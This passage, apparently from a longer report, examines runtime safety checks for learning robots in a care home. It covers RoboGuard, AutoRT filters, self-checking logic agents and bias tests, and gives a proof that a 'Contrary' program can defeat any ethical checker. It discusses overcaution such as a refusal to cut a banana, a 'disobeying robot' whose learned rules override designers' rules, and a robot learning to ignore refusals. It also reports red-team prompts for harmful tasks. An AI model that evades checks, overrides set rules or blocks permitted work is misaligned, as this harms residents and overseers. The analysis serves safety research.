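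RoboGuard updates its constraints as the map changes. In one trial, someone told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from that person. Waiting until then is sensible for preventing a collision, but it would not prevent harm from a search that itself invades privacy.

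### Guardrails for vision-language-action models

RoboGuard can inspect a plan because its robot acts through named commands, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs a stream of motor signals. *HazardArena* (2026) tests such models on pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movement, but the movement is safe in only one. Training on only the safe scenes made the models better at the safe tasks, but also made them carry out the matching unsafe tasks more often. Tests on a physical robot arm showed the same pattern.

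This result matters for any robot that keeps learning. Even if every demonstration in the care home is harmless, the robot could become more dangerous by becoming more capable. A check of only the new lesson would miss this danger, so the check has to cover each use of the skill in its setting.

*HazardArena* also tests two remedies. The first adds examples of refusals to the training data, but the models learned superficial patterns in the examples instead of the reason for refusing. The second uses a vision-language model to block dangerous actions chosen by the robot's policy before the robot carries them out. This needs no retraining, but the checker has the same blind spots as the model it is built on.

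Speed is another constraint. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two loops. A fast loop applies geometric limits, such as a minimum distance from people. A slow loop runs about once a second and uses language and vision-language models to interpret rules and watch the scene. The survey places RoboGuard in the slow loop. The fast loop can stop an arm before it hits someone, but it cannot represent whether a resident agreed to the robot's presence.

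Google DeepMind's current robots also rely on several layers. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the company's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work when the area is clear. They also report that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety constraints and detecting people. According to Parada, a new benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. A checker needs these abilities for the last stage of the pipeline.

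These results come from the developer and mainly concern physical safety. In the model's documentation, Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the model complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, but those policies cover written output rather than a robot's movements. For the previous generation of robots, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that stopping for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care home would therefore still need a conventional safety stop.

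### Comparison with explicit rule enforcement

The main advantage of a language model is that it can handle situations the rules don't specifically mention. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that handwritten rule checks work poorly in cluttered homes because descriptions of the scene are unreliable, objects can interact in too many ways, and engineers cannot write a condition for each danger. A model can apply "respect privacy" to a bathroom door, a diary or a video call without a separate rule for each. It can also apply a rule too broadly, as the refusal to cut a banana shows.

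Explicit enforcement is more consistent than a language model's judgement. SLEEC@run.time always returns the same obligations for the same inputs, whereas a language model's verdict can change with the model, the wording and the randomness setting. RoboGuard has this weakness when it generates its constraints but not when it enforces them.

SLEEC@run.time usually responds in under a tenth of a second, while the slow loop checks only about once a second. A robot can wait a second before setting off with the linen, but not when a resident steps out of a doorway. Each RoboGuard check needs one call to a language model, with about 4,300 tokens (pieces of words) of input and output, so the delay depends heavily on the model and where it runs.

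Language models give explanations that are easier to read than a record of which conditions triggered a SLEEC rule. The checker built by Sermanet and colleagues outputs the rule, a reason and a suggested correction, which a nurse could understand at once. But the same model generates both the verdict and the reason, and the reason may not be what determined the verdict. The SLEEC record, by contrast, describes exactly what the software did. RoboGuard falls between the two, because an engineer can inspect the formula that blocked a plan and the reasoning that led to it.

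### When the planner and the checker make the same mistake

A second check is most useful when its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a planner produces 10 unsafe plans in every 1,000, and a checker misses one unsafe plan in ten. If the errors are independent, an average of one unsafe plan per 1,000 gets through. But if half of the unsafe plans involve a danger that neither model recognises, the checker misses all five of those and one in ten of the other five, so an average of 5.5 get through.

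AutoRT's results fit this pattern. When the team prompted the first step to propose unsafe tasks, the filter with the constitution rejected 34 of 36. When the first step had already followed the same constitution, the filter rejected only 10 of the 15 unsafe tasks that remained, and in ordinary scenes it caught 17 of 31. The numbers are small, and the ordinary scenes differed in other ways. Still, a similar model with the same rules is likely to miss the errors that the first step missed. A filter's success on obviously bad tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will catch a planner's unintended mistakes.

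RoboGuard's planner and interpreter both used GPT-4o, yet few unsafe plans got through. This is partly because the interpreter does not receive the user's request, so the request cannot distort its output. The choice of tasks probably helped too. The unguarded planner refused nearly all the harmful tasks when asked plainly, which suggests that GPT-4o could recognise them as harmful. The trials therefore provide little evidence about dangers that GPT-4o does not recognise.

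Checking plans with a different model from the planner should help, but it is uncertain how much. Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo had different scores with the same constitution, so they cannot have made exactly the same errors. Overall scores don't show how much their errors overlapped, though, and models trained on similar text may well have similar gaps. A better test would collect the planner's mistakes and measure how many each candidate checker finds.

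Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check commands before they reach the robot's body. They did not build the complete system, but they tested a second check on seven dangerous driving commands. The model caught five with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven after they asked it to reason in steps and reminded it that the scene was real. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that refused everything would also have scored 100 per cent.

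Logical constraints add a different kind of protection. Once someone has written the knocking rule as a formula, the planner cannot override it, and the rule applies even if no language model would have generated it. People can write formulas for the dangers they already know and use a language model to look for others. But the constraints still depend on the robot's map. If the map records room 14 as a linen store, the planner will send the robot in without knocking, the language model will find no privacy rule to apply, and the automaton will not enforce the knocking rule.

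## Checking what a robot has come to believe

If the robot's map wrongly lists room 14 as a linen store, no check on its behaviour will find the error. SLEEC@run.time, the consequence engine and RoboGuard all start from what the robot believes about its situation, so someone has to check the belief itself.

A rule database can test whether a belief contradicts another record, is based on a forbidden ground such as ethnicity, lacks a known origin or conflicts with a higher rule. It can't establish whether the belief is true, because that depends on the world and the database contains only rules and records.

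### Facts, generalisations and norms

"Room 14 is a linen store" is a factual claim, so the software can compare it with the home's list of residents. If the list shows someone living in room 14, one of the two records must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The list may be out of date because the resident moved out last week.

"Residents on the top floor do not mind being woken" is a generalisation about people. A rule can exclude some generalisations whether or not they are accurate, such as predictions of a person's honesty from their ethnicity. The rule has to name the purpose as well as the characteristic, because a ban on any use of disability would stop a robot from leaving more room for a wheelchair. Even then, the check can miss a proxy for a forbidden characteristic. If most top-floor residents belong to one ethnic group, a robot acting on the belief about the top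 floor would treat that group worse, even though the belief does not mention ethnicity.

The care-home robot learned the norm "Staff may enter without knocking" by watching. The software can compare this norm with the database's rule on privacy and let the higher-ranked rule prevail, but it can't determine whether the staff would defend the norm or were just in a hurry when they didn't knock.

Beliefs of every kind are easier to check if the robot also stores their provenance, a record of where each one came from and who changed it. A belief without this record may well be true, but nobody can check it against its source. It would be sensible to let the robot use such a belief only where a mistake would do little harm. Provenance matters even more when robots share what they learn, because one robot's false belief can then spread to many others.

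### Logical agents that check themselves

These tests are easiest on a robot that stores its beliefs as written statements. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) designs checks for agents of this type, which are programs made of logical rules. The agents can change those rules as they learn, so she has them check themselves at runtime.

One of her checks tests an action just before the agent performs it. The program gives each of its own statements a name, which lets it contain rules about its own reasoning. When the agent is about to act, the software looks for two of these rules:

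- a "solve" rule, under which the agent may act if the action is allowed and ethical for its present context and role,
- a "solve_not" rule, which blocks the action if the context makes it an exception.

The action goes ahead only if the "solve" rule succeeds and the "solve_not" rule does not. If either rule is missing, the software skips that test. In Costantini's example, an agent meets a possible criminal. In a video game, it may shoot unless small children are watching. In reality, a citizen may call the police, and a police officer may make an arrest.

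The context and the role are entries in the agent's store of beliefs. If the agent has wrongly recorded that it is in a video game, the check will allow the shooting. A check on actions therefore depends on an earlier check of the beliefs it uses.

Her other main check inspects the agent's internal state at regular intervals. It uses a temporal logic in which a designer can require that something holds always, eventually or never during a period, and can attach a repair in case it doesn't. One constraint removes goals that the agent has formed without authority. In substance it is

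NEVER (goal(G) ∧ (¬designer_specified(G) ∨ ¬user_approved(G))) ÷ drop(G)

where ∨ means "or" and the part after ÷ is the repair. Costantini prints ALWAYS instead of NEVER. This is probably a slip, because under her own definition the agent would then drop the goals that both the designer and the user had approved.

Her examples concern goals, actions and resources, but the same form could serve for beliefs. The care-home robot could have the constraint

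NEVER (belief(B) ∧ about_person(B) ∧ ¬has_source(B)) ÷ suspend(B)

This works only if the software correctly labels which beliefs are about people. The robot could also form a belief and act on it between inspections. Costantini recognises this problem for an agent that manages supplies, and suggests inspecting more often or keeping a reserve. Beliefs have no equivalent of a reserve, so the robot should run the check whenever it stores a new one.

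Costantini's experiments measure only speed. An agent managed a queue of up to 500 service requests that was not allowed to contain duplicates. The version with built-in self-checking was slightly slower than an ordinary program for short queues and faster for long ones. This suggests that self-checking is fast enough to be practical, but the test included no ethical rules or learned beliefs. The overhead also grows with the number of constraints, and Costantini advises keeping that number as low as possible.

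### When a learned rule overrides a fixed one

Costantini also describes a "disobeying robot", in which a rule learned for a particular context can block behaviour that the designers built in. No central authority could foresee every such exception. For example, the designers might program the care-home robot to announce itself aloud on entering a room, but the robot could learn that this is wrong at night when the resident is asleep, and stay silent.

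The same feature gives power to whoever the robot learns from. Night staff who dislike interruptions could teach it not to call them. A central authority that had issued a rule on calling for help would then have no assurance that any particular robot still followed it.

How much checking a learned rule needs depends on whether it restricts the robot or permits it something new. A learned "solve_not" rule can only block actions, so it can't authorise anything the designers forbade. But the agent can also learn what counts as "ethical" in the "solve" rule, and in a logic program each added clause widens that category. One learned clause could make unannounced entry count as ethical in this home. An authority could accept learned restrictions, except those on duties such as calling for help, and review every learned permission before the robot uses it. Costantini leaves the content of the ethical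 test to the agent's designer.

### Robots that learned who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns facts and norms together. It stores the probability that each person owns each object, and it stores norms as readable rules, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone".

Suppose the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule's ban on throwing the wallet away then has a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys it only if that strength exceeds a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would throw away a wallet that it believes is probably hers. A lower threshold would make sense for irreversible actions.

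People often teach a fact and a norm in one remark. "Don't, that's Casey's!" tells the robot who owns a mug, that it must leave this mug alone, and that ownership is the reason. If someone stops the robot without giving a reason, the software has to work out whether it was wrong about a fact or is missing a norm. It looks for new norms only if more than 10 per cent of people's instructions conflict with the ones it has. Otherwise, it keeps its norms and revises its beliefs about ownership using Bayes' rule:

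P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot's only norm is not to throw away owned objects, and it gives Casey a 0.3 chance of owning the mug and Blake, independently, a 0.2 chance. The chance that somebody owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. After the reprimand, Casey's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, and Blake's to about 0.45. (They can add up to more than 1 because people can own things jointly.) If the person actually stopped the robot because the mug was full of hot tea, the robot's beliefs are now less accurate, even though it calculated correctly.

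Tan and colleagues tested norm learning in a simulation with 20 blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks and not to collect red ones. It received the correct permissions for some blocks. The team then measured how well its learned rules predicted what was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

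| Blocks with permissions given | Accuracy, ownership certain | Accuracy, ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3 per cent. The learned rules scored well above this, but when examples were few or ownership was uncertain, they often differed considerably in meaning from the real rules. Because many rules can fit a handful of cases, a rule that has predicted correctly so far may fail on the next object, and comparing it with the database might not reveal the error. A person can at least read the rules, notice a wrong one and state the right one directly.

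In another test, the robot had to collect every block it was allowed to, and people corrected its mistakes. Its rules reached 97.5 per cent accuracy, but its beliefs about ownership were 34.4 per cent accurate. The team had told it about only one person's blocks, since who owned the others made no difference to this task. A check on behaviour would have found little wrong with the final rules, but the false beliefs could have led to mistakes if someone had then asked the robot to throw things away.

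In these task tests, the robot recorded its own prediction as right unless someone corrected it. That is reasonable when a researcher watches every move, but in the care home a resident might be asleep or have given up objecting, and the robot would take the silence as confirmation of its bad habits. Recording each belief's provenance would help, because a database could accept a carer's statement as a source and reject a mere lack of objection. Tan and colleagues took a similar precaution with ownership by keeping conclusions drawn from the rules out of the data used to learn the rules, so that the robot would not count its own inferences as evidence.

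They also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. The robot refused when a second user told it to throw away an object belonging to the first. The second user then claimed to be the sole owner, and the robot threw the object away. It had learned the norm and applied it correctly, but it believed whoever spoke last. A rule in the database could require the robot to get confirmation from the recorded owner before accepting such a claim.

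Rolf, Crook and Steil, in *From social interaction to ethical AI*, propose teaching machines more gradually. Their "developmental roadmap" begins with social rewards, such as approval, and uses the idea of "needs" to connect those rewards to the goals a machine pursues. They then suggest a series of experiments towards socially acceptable machines. The paper is a research plan and reports no trained robot. If a robot were taught in stages, maintainers could test what it had learned after each stage before allowing it more freedom.

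### Harmful generalisations that come with the model

Some of a robot's beliefs about people are already in its model when the robot is deployed. In 2022, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested an existing robot algorithm built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The algorithm identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races, and women as "doctors" less often than men (recounted in Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024).

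Azeem and colleagues extended the tests to language models that make decisions for robots. A typical prompt described a security robot that rates people as low, medium or high risk, and ended with a description of one person. The team changed only that description, using terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a robot's own computer.

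Mistral gave "high risk" a probability of at least 0.7 for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. GPT-3.5 rarely gave harmful answers, but it assigned high probabilities to the ones it gave. When predicting the state of an office, it gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8 if the occupant was a "Gypsy", a teenager or a person with ADHD. It also chose a sad face for the robot to show to blind and paralysed people, a response that disabled people regard as demeaning.

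The team calculated a uniformity score to measure how evenly harmful answers were spread across the descriptions. The score is 100 per cent if every description is equally likely to receive a harmful answer, and approaches 0 if only one description receives them. GPT-3.5 scored 20 per cent or less on several tasks, whereas Mistral never scored below 61 per cent. A model with a low overall rate of harmful answers can therefore still treat a few groups severely.

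The results also show that a test can easily miss a bias. GPT-3.5 expected a dirty room from a "Gypsy" but not from a "Romani" person, although English speakers use both words for the same people. It also expected a dirty room from a white man with ADHD but not from a Black man with ADHD. In a rescue task, both models tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive because it reflects other groups' greater vulnerability in disasters, but a rule against all unequal treatment would forbid it.

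These were text prompts to models that are now old, and no robot acted on the answers. There is still reason to expect the problem in newer systems. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), a benchmark of visual bias in robots that handle objects, points out that vision-language-action models and robots with a separate planner both rely on an underlying vision-language model to perceive their surroundings, and so can inherit its biases.

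In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would stop a car for someone about to cross the road. An earlier study of human drivers in the United States had found that Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer. The team described 3,157 real street scenes in text, removed any mention of who the pedestrian was, and then made versions that differed only in the pedestrian's identity.

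| Model | How often it stopped |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% with no gender given, 61% for a woman, 10% for a paralysed person |
| Llama-3.1 | 95% for a paralysed person, at least 99.6% for every other disability description |
| Mistral | 98% for a woman, 97% for a man |
| GPT-4o | nearly always, with some differences of about half a percentage point by religion |

All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. Qwen-3's differences are large enough to rule it out for this job. GPT-4o's differences are statistically significant mainly because there were so many scenes, but a difference of half a percentage point would still mean one more failure to stop in every 200 encounters.

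Photographs are harder to test because nobody can find two that differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues asked each vision-language model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. They kept the photographs for which the model answered yes to both, then asked separately whether the car should stop and which groups the pedestrian seemed to belong to. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7 per cent of the people it classed as fair-skinned and 0 per cent of those it classed as dark-skinned. The team warns that this test is less robust than the text version because the scenes still differ in other ways.

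The models' answers were also inconsistent. All four models had already indicated that the car needed to stop, yet their median stopping rates across groups were between 1 and 30 per cent. A simple test for contradictions would have rejected all four before anyone compared the groups.

Removing personal details from the robot's input might reduce the bias, since the models on average stopped more often without them. The filter would have to be thorough, because a model the team used to describe the street scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked. Filtering would also hide useful details, such as a pedestrian's wheelchair, which may mean they need more time to cross.

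### Beliefs held in network weights

These models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers called weights. Each weight affects many outputs, and a belief such as "paralysed people can wait" is a tendency spread over many weights rather than a stored sentence. An engineer can find, read and delete a rule in the ownership robot, but a belief in a neural network has no entry to search for and no recorded source. Retraining the network to remove the belief may change other behaviour.

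The practical method is to change one detail and compare the model's results, as Azeem and colleagues and Yoldas and colleagues did. This needs no access to the weights, but it covers only the details someone thought to change. The number of tests also grows quickly when details are combined. The street-scene test needed 12,628 texts for gender alone and 176,792 for gender combined with disability.

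Asking the model what it believes is easier but less reliable, because its answer may not match how it acts. It may also refuse to answer. A safeguard against discrimination made GPT-4o refuse to classify the people in the photographs by gender or ethnicity, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of that test, which was meant to detect a different kind of discrimination.

Engineers with access to the network can also record its internal activity in many situations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect information such as whether a resident has refused. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the robot may not use it. Engineers can test whether it does by altering the internal activity and observing whether the behaviour changes, a method called steering. Yoldas and colleagues suggest steering as a possible remedy for the biases they found, but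 did not test it. Both methods require engineers to decide in advance which belief to look for.

### The resident who refuses her drink

The care-home robot has concluded that it can ignore one resident's refusals. If it stores beliefs as statements, the software can separate this conclusion into an observation, a prediction and a norm. Suppose the log shows that she refused 12 drinks and took 9 of them after a carer insisted. From this, the robot predicted that she will probably take a drink if someone insists, and then adopted the norm that it may insist.

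The count matches the log, so it passes. The prediction doesn't rely on forbidden grounds, but its provenance shows that all 12 visits happened on the same carer's shifts, so the software marks it as weakly supported. The norm conflicts with a higher rule that a resident's refusal stands unless someone with authority has decided otherwise. The software therefore suspends the norm, and the robot accepts her refusal and tells the staff. The software also has to record that it rejected the norm, or the robot could infer the norm again from the same 12 visits.

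If the belief is in the robot's weights, engineers cannot suspend it as they could a stored statement. They could test for it by simulating pairs of visits that differ only in whether the resident says "no, thank you". If the robot is almost as likely to keep offering the cup when she refuses as when she doesn't, her refusal has little effect on it. Repeating the test with other simulated residents would show whether it has begun to ignore their refusals too. Until someone retrains the robot, an enforcer would have to block any second offer after a refusal.

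Neither version of the check can show why she took those nine drinks. She may have changed her mind or found it easier to drink than to argue. If she is drinking too little, accepting every refusal could also harm her. Someone has to talk to her, preferably someone other than the carer who insisted.

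## What a runtime check cannot establish

A check can fail for lack of data, as with the resident's nine drinks, but even a checker with complete data has limits. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) consider a checker that can read two robots' programs and all their sensor data. They prove that no such checker, if small and fast enough for a robot to run, can always decide correctly whether one robot's action towards the other is ethical.

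The theorem also covers legality and any other non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial here if, in at least one situation, a robot could send either a message that has the property or one that lacks it.

### A robot that does the opposite

Suppose one robot in the care home is waiting outside an occupied bedroom, and another can send it either "knock first", which is ethical, or "go straight in", which is not. The checker receives both robots' programs, along with the waiting robot's internal state and situation. It must then predict, yes or no, whether the other robot's message will be ethical.

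Assume that a perfect checker exists. An engineer could then give the first robot a program, here called Contrary, that works as follows.

1. Read the program of the robot at the door.
2. Ask the checker whether a robot with that program would send an ethical message to another robot with the same program at this door.
3. If the answer is yes, send "go straight in".
4. If the answer is no, send "knock first".

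If the robot at the door has an ordinary program, the checker's answer concerns that program, and there is no contradiction. But if both robots run Contrary, the message checked in step 2 is the one the first robot is about to send. If the checker answers yes, the robot sends "go straight in", which is unethical. If the checker answers no, the robot sends "knock first", which is ethical. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

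The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so a better algorithm would not help. It does depend on these assumptions:

- Engineers can build a robot to run any program that fits a broad framework, including Contrary.
- The robot can read the other robot's program and internal state, and can run the checker itself.
- In the situation at the door, the message depends only on the receiving robot and its circumstances. Otherwise, two robots running Contrary could send different messages because they had different memories.
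- The checker always answers yes or no, never "I don't know", and gives the same answer to the same question.
- The checker has to be right about every robot, including one designed to defeat it.

The checker's size is limited because the robot has to run it. If robots have unlimited memory, the theorem rules out larger checkers as well.

### What an enforcer can still do

Contrary defeats a checker that predicts a message from the sender's program. An enforcer between the robot's software and its transmitter or motors doesn't have to predict anything, because it checks the message Contrary eventually produces. If that message is "go straight in", the enforcer blocks it. Contrary could first test the message on a copy of the enforcer and find that it is forbidden, but the verdict applies to the message, so it stays correct even if Contrary then tries to send it.

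An enforcer can also refuse whenever it is unsure, which the theorem doesn't allow. It will then block some acceptable actions, but it can stop every forbidden action that it describes correctly.

A third way around the theorem is to restrict the programs that robots may run, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest. For example, a care home could accept only robots whose planning software has no access to the checker.

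They also conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor", by which they mean a way to verify that robots' interactions will always be ethical. The theorem doesn't rule out Arkin's governor, because it only tests each proposed shot before the weapon fires.

Their advice that ethical laws should leave no room for differing opinions is less convincing. Their example is a trolley-problem rule that always puts the passengers' survival first. A firm rule is easier to apply, but the robot could still send a message that follows or breaks it, so by their own definition the property would remain non-trivial and the theorem would still apply.

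### Approving a behaviour in advance

The theorem is more relevant to a check that approves a learned behaviour once, for all future use, because that check has to predict what the robot will do. Rice's theorem, an older result about such predictions, states that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

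Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, whose programs repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and must produce an action each time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore prove a version for robots with unlimited memory. They describe a robot that behaves properly while running 100 steps of an unrelated computation in each cycle. If the computation ever finishes, the robot switches to behaviour that can break the rules. To certify this robot, an observer would have to know whether the computation will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

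Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recount that Englert, Siebert and Ziegler connected the halting problem with machine ethics in 2014 by constructing a case in which the right decision depends on whether another agent's program will halt. A robot would face such a case if, for example, it had to decide whether to start a machine that would injure someone only if the machine's program finished, but few decisions in a care home are like this.

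Real robots have far too many possible inputs for an engineer to test the response to each one in practice, although their finite memory makes this possible in principle. Even a 10 by 10 image made of black and white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. An engineer can only test a sample of inputs or prove something about a simplified model.

Judging a single written plan is easier than judging a program, but the work still depends on the ethical principle. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel have studied how hard it is to judge plans under several principles. A simple count shows why the principle matters. Take a plan of ten steps, with ten possible actions at each step:

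- To apply a list of forbidden actions, the checker looks at each step once, which takes 10 tests.
- To find out whether the robot could have avoided some harm by leaving out steps, it may have to consider every selection of steps, of which there are 2^10, or 1,024.
- To confirm that no other ten-step plan has better results, it may have to compare 10^10 plans, or ten billion.

Good search methods can often skip most comparisons of whole plans, but no known method can do so in every case. A robot at a bedroom door should therefore use rules about actions and leave these comparisons for decisions that can wait.

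### Behaviours that no rule covers

Even a fast and accurate check can only apply the rules it has. Suppose talkative residents slow down the care-home robot's drinks round, so it learns to visit them last. Their tea arrives cold, and the people who most want company wait longest for a visit. The robot still knocks before entering, accepts refusals and touches no one, so it has broken no rule on privacy, consent or safety.

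SLEEC@run.time would let this habit continue. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the states that a robot can be in, from an ethical point of view, into three regions:

- In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule is triggered.
- In the "ethics-critical" region, a rule is triggered, and the robot can put things right by carrying out the obligation.
- In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. A robot can end up here because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete or because it fails to carry out an obligation.

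The cold tea belongs in the third region because the rules are incomplete. But no rule is triggered, so the software places it in the first. It cannot distinguish the two regions because the rule model returns no obligation in either case.

De Sanctis and colleagues' definition of "ethics-respectful" assumes a complete set of rules, and they list missing rules among the threats to their study's validity. Their own set had no rule for a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising until one of the four reviewers suggested one. Before that, a robot that ignored the complaint would presumably have passed the check.

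### Permission or refusal by default

The maintainers of a rule database have to decide what a robot should do when no rule applies. They can let it do anything that no rule forbids (permission by default), as SLEEC@run.time does, or only what some rule permits (refusal by default). Arkin's governor is close to refusal by default, since it blocks any shot that nobody has ordered.

Refusal by default gives better protection against unforeseen harmful behaviour, but it also blocks helpful behaviour that nobody foresaw. If a resident drops her walking stick and no rule permits the robot to pick it up, the robot leaves it on the floor, where she may trip over it. The robot would also need approval for each harmless improvement, such as a quicker way to stack linen, so it would lose much of the benefit of learning.

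Blocking a movement partway through an action can be dangerous. If a resident is leaning on the robot's arm when the enforcer blocks the next movement, the robot can't safely let go or switch off. Each blocked movement needs a safe alternative, such as holding still and calling a carer.

Refusal by default also misses some new behaviours. The robot's software might describe each stop on the drinks round as "deliver tea to room 9", which a rule permits. The enforcer would then approve every delivery, even though the order of the visits causes the harm. To catch the habit, the software would have to describe the whole round and detect that the order had changed.

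A mixed policy seems best for a care home. The robot could be required to have explicit permission to touch people, enter bedrooms, handle medicine or share personal data, but be free to try other things. It would log every change in its behaviour for a person to review. The new order of visits would pass the runtime check at first, but someone reading the log might notice that the same three residents always came last.

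### When the words do not match the sensors

A rule can cover a behaviour and still give the wrong result because of its grounding, the link between a word in the rule and what the sensors can detect. In the rehabilitation robot's rules, "too warm" means 26 degrees Celsius or above. A thermometer near an open window might show 24 degrees while the patient overheats across the room. A better-placed thermometer would fix that, but it would not help a frail patient for whom 25 degrees is already too warm, because there the definition is wrong.

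Many ethical words are harder to define than "too warm". In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey asks how a robot could recognise harm at all. She observes that Asimov's laws seem to concern immediate physical injury, but a robot's actions can also cause emotional distress, or injury much later. She also recounts Matthias's criticism of Arkin's governor, which cited a rule of engagement from Kosovo. The rule allowed soldiers to use minimum force against someone about to endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to know what the person intended.

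"Consent" raises a similar problem in the care home. A microphone can detect that a resident said "yes", but not whether she heard the question or was just being polite. If the rule-writers define consent as the word "yes", the robot will sometimes act without consent even when it follows the rule.

The right response also depends on context. Winfield, Michael, Pitt and Evers point out in *Machine Ethics* (2019) that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence changes the situation for a care robot. They think risk and context are difficult to perceive accurately, even in a controlled environment.

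The more conditions a rule has, the more likely the robot is to misjudge at least one. A rule might depend on whether a room is occupied, whether the resident is awake and whether she has answered. If the robot judges each condition correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets all three right is 0.95³, or about 0.86. It will therefore get at least one wrong about one time in seven. Some of these errors won't change the verdict, but executing the rule correctly won't fix those that do.

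### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a fleet of robots learns 100,000 behaviours in a year, and 100 of them break a rule. The check catches 95 of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
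| Acceptable | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5 per cent) are real, so an alarm on its own is weak evidence that a behaviour is wrong. The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of violations from 1 in 1,000 among all behaviours to about 1 in 20,000 among those it passes.

False alarms cause problems however the robot responds to them. If it refuses everything the check flags, it blocks about 21 acceptable behaviours for each violation it stops. If it asks a person, and each case takes two minutes, that person spends about 70 hours a year on the alarms. A reviewer who has seen 20 false alarms in a row may well start approving flagged behaviours without reading them, and then miss a real violation.

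Laboratory tests can hide this problem, because they often contain many violations. If half of the 100,000 behaviours broke a rule, about 98 per cent of the same check's alarms would be correct. In AutoRT's ordinary scenes, about one proposed task in eight was unsuitable, and 17 of the filter's 45 rejections were correct. If only one task in a thousand were unsuitable and the filter's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one rejection in 200 would be correct.

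A second check on the flagged behaviours would reduce false alarms. If it recognised 90 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 86 violations and 100 acceptable behaviours would remain flagged. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the number of missed violations would rise from 5 to about 14. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is doubtful if both rely on similar language models or the same sensors.

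### Whether to keep robots out of moral situations

These limits could be a reason to improve the checks, or to give robots fewer decisions that need checking. Sharkey sees value in both but argues that the second is more responsible. In her view, a decision requires moral competence if the situation is ambiguous, the decision depends on understanding the people involved, and there is no single correct answer. Deciding when to stop a child from doing something meets these criteria, as does deciding whether a customer in a bar should have another drink, but landing an aircraft smoothly does not.

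She examined the ethical robots of the time and found that each worked only in a narrow setting, such as keeping another robot out of a hole or reminding a patient to take medicine. None came close to the abilities Malle lists for moral competence, which include a system of norms, moral judgement and the ability to explain decisions. She also takes seriously the view that morality grew out of the way mammals care for themselves and their young. A robot without a living body cannot feel pain or care about itself, so she doubts that it could care about others.

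Her point about narrow settings is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2017, because language models can apply a rule to situations nobody listed, though not always sensibly.

Sharkey also rejects the suggestion that researchers should build such robots to discover their limits. She argues that developers are more interested in showing what their robots can do, and that the limits are usually obvious without a test. Her argument is persuasive for a robot nanny, because the test itself could harm a child, but less persuasive for small laboratory robots, since a trial exposed the dithering of Winfield's robot.

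She thinks it would be more accurate to describe Winfield's work as addressing safety than as creating "minimally ethical" robots. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and his co-authors answer this type of objection with an example. A child absorbed in her phone is about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and a passer-by stops her. This keeps her safe, but it is also a moral act because the passer-by foresaw the harm and chose to prevent it. They concede that a robot has no intentions of its own, but argue that its designers do and that the robot puts their good intentions into practice.

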